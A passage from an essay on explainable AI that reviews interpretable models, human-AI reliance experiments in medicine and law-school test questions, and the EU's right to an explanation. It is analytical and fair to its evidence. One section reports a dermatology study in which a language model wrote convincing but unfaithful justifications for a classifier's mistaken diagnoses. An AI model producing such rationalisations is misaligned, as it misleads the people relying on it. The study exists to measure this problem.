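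### Interpretable models for tables

Rudin also argues that black boxes are usually unnecessary. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She points out that the graph DARPA used to illustrate the trade-off in its 2016 call for proposals was not based on data.

Her best-known example, a rival to COMPAS, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it wrongly predicted arrests, and wrongly predicted no arrest, about as often as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries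 will have at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found this one in under a minute.

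The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because COMPAS isn't a complex machine learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is more relevant. Its organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead. Their model predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did, and it won a prize.

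She also offers a reason to expect such results. Many datasets have a large set of models whose accuracy is close to the best, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Brunet and colleagues found many near-best models in their lending and insurance data, where they made explanations unstable. Rudin sees having many such models as an advantage, because a developer can choose one that people can read. Her argument gives reason to expect a simple, accurate model but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset.

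Later comparisons support her in part. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven tabular datasets, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect. They include XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and two traditional interpretable models, logistic regression and a single decision tree. The better of these two was only 0.015 behind XGBoost on two datasets, but 0.098 and 0.190 behind on two others. The paper's own model, a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, was at most 0.02 behind XGBoost on six of the seven. The paper counts this network as fully interpretable, though it is surely harder to follow than a short list of rules.

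A popular compromise is the generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds them up:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The bank's formula is an additive model, with a curve for income that rises and then goes flat, and a straight line for savings. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns such curves from data and can add terms for pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBM as consistently competitive with XGBoost, but its source is the EBM software's own documentation. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM was among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably ahead at sorting cases into classes. They compared the methods only with one another, but they cite an earlier study of additive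 models that found strong evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 models on 51 tabular tasks and found that newer neural networks matched or beat boosted trees such as XGBoost. Some of these networks are foundation models, which can predict outcomes for a new table without further training. An interpretable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still be less accurate than the best black box. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the benchmark now covers EBM and seven foundation models, so developers can compare them on the same data. Researchers are also trying to make foundation models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses a technique that predicts from a weighted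 average of known cases, much as a doctor might compare a patient with earlier ones.

How much a small loss of accuracy matters depends on the use. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports the view that black boxes are probably no more accurate than interpretable models on the kind of data lenders use, in which case lenders have little reason to accept one. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies to Rudin that interpretable models are inadequate for many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average.

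Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the difference in accuracy varies so much between datasets that someone has to measure it each time. An interpretable model also solves only part of the problem, since people may still use it badly.

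### Images and language

Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, where a single pixel means nothing. Her example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known examples. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

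The comparisons produce the label, so the explanation is not a rationalisation. But only this last step is interpretable, because the layers that determine whether two patches look alike are still those of an ordinary deep network. A user can see that the network matched one throat to another, but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting.

Interpretable models are even harder to build for language. A developer can sort short messages with a readable list of weighted words, but nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, as Moshkovitz and colleagues noted in 2026. Following Rudin's advice would therefore mean keeping large language models out of high-stakes decisions, unless there is some other way to justify relying on them.

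### Verifying the output instead

Afroogh and colleagues point out that doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests showed that it was effective. They propose that experts in each field treat AI systems similarly, with standard tests, review panels, certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and audits once it is in use. Ordinary users would rely on the certified system as patients rely on a prescription. For systems in which several AI agents call tools in an order that isn't fixed beforehand, the researchers recommend detailed logs and rules that software enforces while the agents run.

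Good test results are a reason to rely on a model even if nobody can explain it. Judging a model by its test results avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, and it answers Rudin's claim that people can't trust a black box if they can't trust its explanation.

The proposal works best where experts can check an answer soon after they get it, as a programmer can by running a piece of code. When a model predicts that a loan applicant will default, experts must wait years to check the prediction, and they can never check it if the bank refuses the loan. In such cases, they can certify only the model's average record, which doesn't show whether it treated a particular applicant correctly.

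Tests can also share the model's flaws, as they did for the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". A panel that looked only at its test results might have certified it. The comparison with medicines is weakest here, since a drug is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model may depend on something peculiar to the hospital that supplied its data. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Such a network can become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

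Afroogh and colleagues would let developers keep analysing how models work internally. They object mainly to giving users the results as reasons for a decision. Certifiers would also need this internal analysis to find faults that their tests miss because the test data contain the same faults as the model.

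## Do explanations help people notice that an AI is wrong?

A model that does very well in tests still makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. One of the main arguments for explainable AI is that explanations help this person catch the mistakes.

People who take advice from an AI can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting its output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the person's accuracy is

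accuracy = a × (share answered correctly when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (share answered correctly when the AI is wrong)

Suppose doctors choose between two diagnoses with the help of an AI that is right 80% of the time. An explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 0.8 × 10 = 8 points of accuracy from cases where the AI is right and lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 points from cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy rises by 6 points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice errors, and studies have to measure accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

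### The dispute in medicine

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that doctors can't use current methods to decide whether to trust a particular diagnosis. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight part of a lung, but that area contains irrelevant detail as well as signs of disease, and the map doesn't show which of them affected the result. The doctor has to guess, and tends to assume that the network responded to whatever a doctor would have noticed there. A map that highlights a sensible area is therefore reassuring even if the diagnosis is wrong.

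They recommended thorough validation instead, on data from the hospital where the model was developed and from others, and they opposed requiring explanations for clinical use. They accepted that explanations can be useful for studying a model's behaviour across many patients. Babic and colleagues made a related criticism in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they said explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better.

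Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) replied to these and other critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They say the problem with heat maps mostly concerns images, where a single pixel has no meaning. An entry in a health record does have meaning, so if an explanation singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction.

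But a familiar input can still have a misleading score. For example, a model might use age only to interpret a patient's blood pressure. A doctor who rejected the prediction because it relied on age would be ignoring good advice.

Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a false one, since hospitals can demand both. Clinical trials are slow and expensive and often enroll unrepresentative patients, so it helps if developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial begins. This is a good reason to give explanations to developers, but it doesn't show that a doctor should use them to judge a single diagnosis.

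They are also unpersuaded by the comparison with medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. They think AI is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because its users need to know how it can fail. They answer the objection that people misread explanations by pointing out that researchers also misread p-values, which they say is no reason to abandon significance testing, though some statisticians have proposed doing so. They propose training users, but training can work only if the explanation contains something that would alert a trained user to an error.

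Explanations may not help people notice that an AI is wrong. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, found that three standard explanation methods disagreed with one another, and with a radiologist, about which parts of a mammogram mattered.

### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned 231 to receive an AI's predictions alone and 226 to receive predictions with heat maps.

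Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI predictions and served as the baseline. Six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The remaining case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

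Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with AI.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they clearly did not recover the full loss.

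The result is striking because the maps could give clinicians who understood them grounds to discard a biased prediction. For the model that relied on age, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Most participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased in this way, so the kind of training that Cinà and colleagues recommend might have improved the result. The clinicians also saw the biased model only three times each, which gave them little chance to learn its pattern of errors.

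### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, covers a larger set of explanations. Ghassemi is one of its senior authors. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

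Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read a written justification. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
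| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation increased both the gains and the losses. The written justifications had the largest effect in both directions, and the extra loss they caused when the AI was wrong was statistically significant. They look best in the last column only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, a justification added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, the justifications would do net harm once its accuracy fell below about 58%:

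4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a), so a = 6.5 / 11.3 ≈ 0.58

The justifications were also plausible without being faithful, because a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote them to support whatever the image classifier had predicted. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, the text's advantage over heat maps and similar images was clearest among the explanations they had rated poor.

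In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and using AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors from the AI's errors.

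That conclusion needs some caution. If doctors get only one case in nine right, their accuracy could hardly fall even if they followed all the bad advice. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", which supports their interpretation. But they counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, which would include a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer.

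Explanations did not clearly help the doctors. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They gained 25.8 points with it and 17.7 points with a written justification, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the written justification, however, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08.

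Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but among doctors who received written justifications, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first.

Other medical studies fit the view that explanations affect confidence more reliably than accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed moles without AI, then with its predictions, then with predictions plus an explanation that named the signs of melanoma and outlined them on the image. Trust and confidence rose, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as another case in which explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Averages can also hide large differences between people.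 In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, some clinicians did worse at estimating the age of a fetus from ultrasound images with explanations than without.

### Annotated brain scans

The most favourable medical result comes from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), in which 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT scans. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors or trainees. Everyone reviewed every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan.

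*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right about 80% of the cases. When it was right and its advice came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would then be right about 88% of the time. Confidence rose slightly, and reading time did not change significantly.

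That figure combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the annotations, and it covers only correct advice, so it doesn't measure whether readers catch errors. Gaube and colleagues do report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. They also found that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. This is partly because the AI was usually right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader has four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In a hospital with a less accurate AI, over-reliance could do more damage.

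Annotations may work here because they are easy to check. A radiologist can examine a marked spot and decide whether it is blood without knowing how the network found it. This help is harder to give when the AI misses a bleed, because there is no spot to mark.

### Transparent models and team accuracy

People may overlook errors because post-hoc explanations are poor. If so, Rudin's advice to use interpretable models should help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers made sure that the versions behaved almost identically.

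People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, which is one of the standard tests of understanding. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely when that would have helped them.

The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting these large errors than people who saw only its output. The weights probably overloaded them with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment. In a follow-up, pointing out the unusual features reduced this disadvantage.

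The explanation in this experiment was perfectly faithful, because it was the model itself. Unfaithful explanations can mislead people, but faithfulness alone doesn't ensure that they notice a wrong answer. The weights show how the model reached its price, but not that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment, which a participant needed to know to spot the error.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether a person and an AI together can do better than either alone. Earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations, but in those studies the AI was better than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered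 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

The teams sometimes did better than either the person or the AI alone when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Lay people later showed the same pattern with skin photographs.

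### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that over-reliance is often a reasonable choice. Checking an answer takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they expect to gain. In a simplified version of this idea, a person checks if

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of catching an error) > cost of checking

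If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and catching an error is worth 50p, checking an answer is worthwhile only if the effort is worth less than 10p. An explanation that takes as long to study as the problem itself doesn't reduce that effort, so people ignore it or take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions it also showed a path as an explanation. On easy mazes the path made little difference, because people could check the answer quickly without it. On hard mazes it reduced over-reliance on the AI. Explanations that were harder to read reduced over-reliance less, and people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned more money.

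Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. A path through a maze is an unusual explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, even if it doesn't show how the AI found the exit. On this view, most feature scores don't help people make better decisions, even if they accurately show what the model relied on. For example, a list showing that a model relied on income and savings gives a loan officer no quick way to check whether the applicant will repay.

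*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines written explanations from language models. In its first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a text or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but seeing the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their confidence, which on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

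The second study gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each, along with an AI that answered six of them correctly. The third gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, and the AI again answered six correctly. Each group had 20 people. "Probabilities" in the table means participants saw the probability the model assigned to each option.

| Task and support | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Overall |
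|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation from the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected 30 of the AI's errors, while people shown a fluent explanation corrected 13. Each group had 20 people and a total of 80 chances to correct the AI. The first version of the paper presented this as proof that explanations hide errors, but with so few corrections, the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. That version also printed the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which is probably a mistake. A revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted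 Decision-Making*, reports a new test of error correction with p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance, and describes the differences as not statistically significant.

The LSAT results were the opposite. With the AI's written explanations, people followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. No group answered the questions without AI, so the study can't show whether people with explanations would also have beaten people working alone. The paper again gives one test statistic for both accuracy and error correction, so the evidence on error correction is uncertain.

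If the LSAT result holds, the effort of checking explanations may be the reason. An LSAT explanation is a written argument about a written passage, so a reader can compare each step with the passage. To check a description of shapes, the reader first has to translate it back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they point out that the two tasks also used different models, explanations and probabilities, so their experiments can't isolate the cause.

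Probabilities can also fail to warn people of errors. On the LSAT questions, the language model often gave its wrong answers a probability close to 100%. Even accurate probabilities help only if people can do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly followed the AI's advice more often when its confidence was high. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

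Written explanations weren't persuasive in every recent experiment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the text became more persuasive, but it hardly changed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two different types. The AI's expressed certainty affected their confidence more clearly than either type of explanation did.

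### The average effect

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of the early experiments. People who had an AI and its explanations performed better than people without any AI, but no better than people who saw only the AI's predictions. The first comparison makes explainable AI look successful because it counts the benefit of the predictions as a benefit of the explanations.

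Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither giving explanations nor giving the AI's confidence made a significant difference to this result.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably also good at recognising wrong advice about it. AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments and are now better than people at more tasks, and those are the tasks where human review is least effective at catching errors.

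Some explanations may be useful even if the average effect is near zero. That average is what one would expect if some explanations make answers easier to check, as the path through the maze does, and others only make answers more convincing. Experimenters have tested many more of the second kind because the standard methods produce them.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) blames the way most systems first recommend one option and then explain why they chose it. A user who has a different option in mind learns nothing about it and can only accept or reject the recommendation. Experts usually compare several options instead. A doctor, for example, looks for findings that support or contradict each possible diagnosis and narrows them down.

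Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, supports that process. The user picks a hypothesis, perhaps from a short list the system provides, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The user can then do the same for other hypotheses. The system doesn't have to recommend any of them. Miller expects less over-reliance because the system offers no single answer to accept. He also expects less under-reliance because users keep control of the decision and have a reason to look at the evidence.

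One way to calculate such evidence is a measure called weight of evidence:

W(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis and e is a finding. The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose a doctor suspects heart failure in a breathless patient who has swollen ankles and a fever. If 60% of patients with heart failure have swollen ankles, compared with 20% of other breathless patients, the weight of that finding is log 3, or about 1.10. If 10% of patients with heart failure have a fever, compared with 40% of the others, its weight is log 0.25, or about −1.39. If the two findings are independent within each group, the weights add up to −0.29, which reduces the odds of heart failure by a quarter. The doctor sees both findings and can disagree with either, perhaps because the patient's ankles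 have been swollen for years.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. One group received a recommendation with an explanation, another received an explanation without a recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price level. The third group made the most accurate decisions and relied less on wrong output. However, they under-relied on the system slightly more than participants who received recommendations, contrary to what Miller had hoped. The results are encouraging, but Miller helped to run the test, and guessing house prices is very different from diagnosing patients.

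A study of radiologists shows that listing several options is not enough to help people notice an AI's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied how a language model explained its diagnoses. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning and relied on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, the form most familiar from medical practice, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Such a list lacks the main part of Miller's proposal, a balanced account of the evidence for and against each option. Step-by-step reasoning may have done better because radiologists could compare the steps with the image.

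Evaluative AI also requires more work from its users, who have to examine several hypotheses instead of receiving one recommendation. The maze experiments suggest that people will skip this work if the effort seems greater than the benefit. The weights also have to be right, because a system that learned them from biased data would present biased evidence. Someone worried about a mole may not know enough to weigh the evidence, and would then depend on the system's presentation as much as they would have depended on its recommendation.

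## Can a person use an explanation to challenge a decision?

When a bank or employer rejects someone because of an AI's output, that person cannot ignore the output the way a doctor can ignore an AI diagnosis they distrust. To challenge the decision, they need evidence to persuade the organisation, a regulator or a court that it was wrong. European law now gives people a right to an explanation in many of these cases, partly to provide that evidence.

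### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

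The firm told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also gave her a score, which indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose more. The firm went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough.

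CK challenged the city's decision in a Viennese court, which asked an expert what CK needed to know. The expert said she needed the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires.

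Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a firm can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. The main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which is a separate right under Article 22.

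The CJEU added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation but is broader, since it could also cover changes that would have made no difference. Shapley values for a single case don't suit this purpose well, because the impossibility theorem shows that a person can't reliably use them to infer how changing the data would affect the result.

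The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, but the judgment gives CK little means of checking whether it is. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be enough for her to verify the firm's account. The CJEU confirmed her right to check the data about her, but it did not require the firm to give her other people's scores, which the expert had thought necessary for checking the method. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide this in advance, as Austria had done with a law that normally refused access in such cases.

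### Two newer rights

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the CJEU read this broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that an agency's score counts as a decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The right may still not apply if a bank's staff give real weight to other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

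Article 86 of the AI Act has probably applied since August 2026, but this is not certain. The Act's general starting date was 2 August, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, says that this date did not change. But the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has extended deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the original proposal postponed Chapter III of the Act, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so postponing Chapter III probably does not delay it. An organisation could argue that it does, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III. Even if people have a right to an explanation, they may not know that there is anything to ask about. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI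 Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* reports a grace period for the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved.

The new Consumer Credit Directive has the lowest threshold. It requires only that a lender's assessment involve automated processing of personal data, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. Górski also argues that the directive replaces Article 86 for consumer credit, since Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because a monthly phone subscription is not normally a credit agreement.

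| | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | solely automated, including scores that a company draws strongly on | the procedure and principles actually applied | yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | based on the output of listed high-risk systems, even with a human involved | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | probably, since 2 August |
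| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | credit assessments that involve automated processing | the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | yes, since 20 November, through each country's own law |

The laws require different kinds of explanation, so no single method is likely to satisfy all of them. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) compares data protection law with other areas of law, such as product liability, and concludes that each requires explanations with different properties. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes ranking methods by how well their properties, such as faithfulness and robustness, match the AI Act's requirements.

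### Explanation or justification

Górski doubts that technical methods can satisfy any of these laws by themselves. Developers created the methods for their own use, and when researchers showed lawyers the output, such as a text with the influential passages highlighted, the lawyers did not know what to do with it. Górski calls giving such output to a consumer "regulatory fiction", because the company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing they can act on.

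Górski cites a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian court that required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. An applicant could then learn that income generally makes up half of the score without learning that their own refusal was due to their credit history.

Górski's alternative is to require a justification. A judge has to state the facts, cite the relevant rules and show how the conclusion follows, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired during the trial or what mood they were in. A judge who relies on an expert's report can't just say that the expert decided, and he thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

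A bank can't defend a refusal in this way without saying why the facts matter, which gives the applicant something to dispute. But a judge's reasons are useful partly because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. If a bank can replace one failed justification with another, the applicant gains nothing. A justification may also be unrelated to how the system reached its score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against fabrication. But in the experiment on skin diagnosis, a language model justified whatever the classifier had predicted, including its mistakes. The CJEU requires a firm to explain what it actually did, so a convincing justification isn't enough if it doesn't reflect how the system reached its score.

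A person may be unable to contest even a faithful explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told she was rejected for "insufficient credit history" but can't check whether this is accurate or whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way. The paper argues that research and regulation have concentrated on giving people reasons and neglected access to evidence, a place to bring complaints, clear standards and effective remedies.

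### Opposed interests

Engineers debugging their own model want an explanation to be as informative as possible. A bank that has refused a loan has less reason to want this, since the applicant may use the explanation against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its criticism on this difference. It argues that an explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it is true, but that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. The decision-maker can choose among many defensible explanations, and has an interest in avoiding a challenge.

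They identify four choices that affect the result.

- **The method.** Four methods gave markedly different feature scores for the same person and the same model.
- **The settings**, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the measure of distance for a counterfactual.
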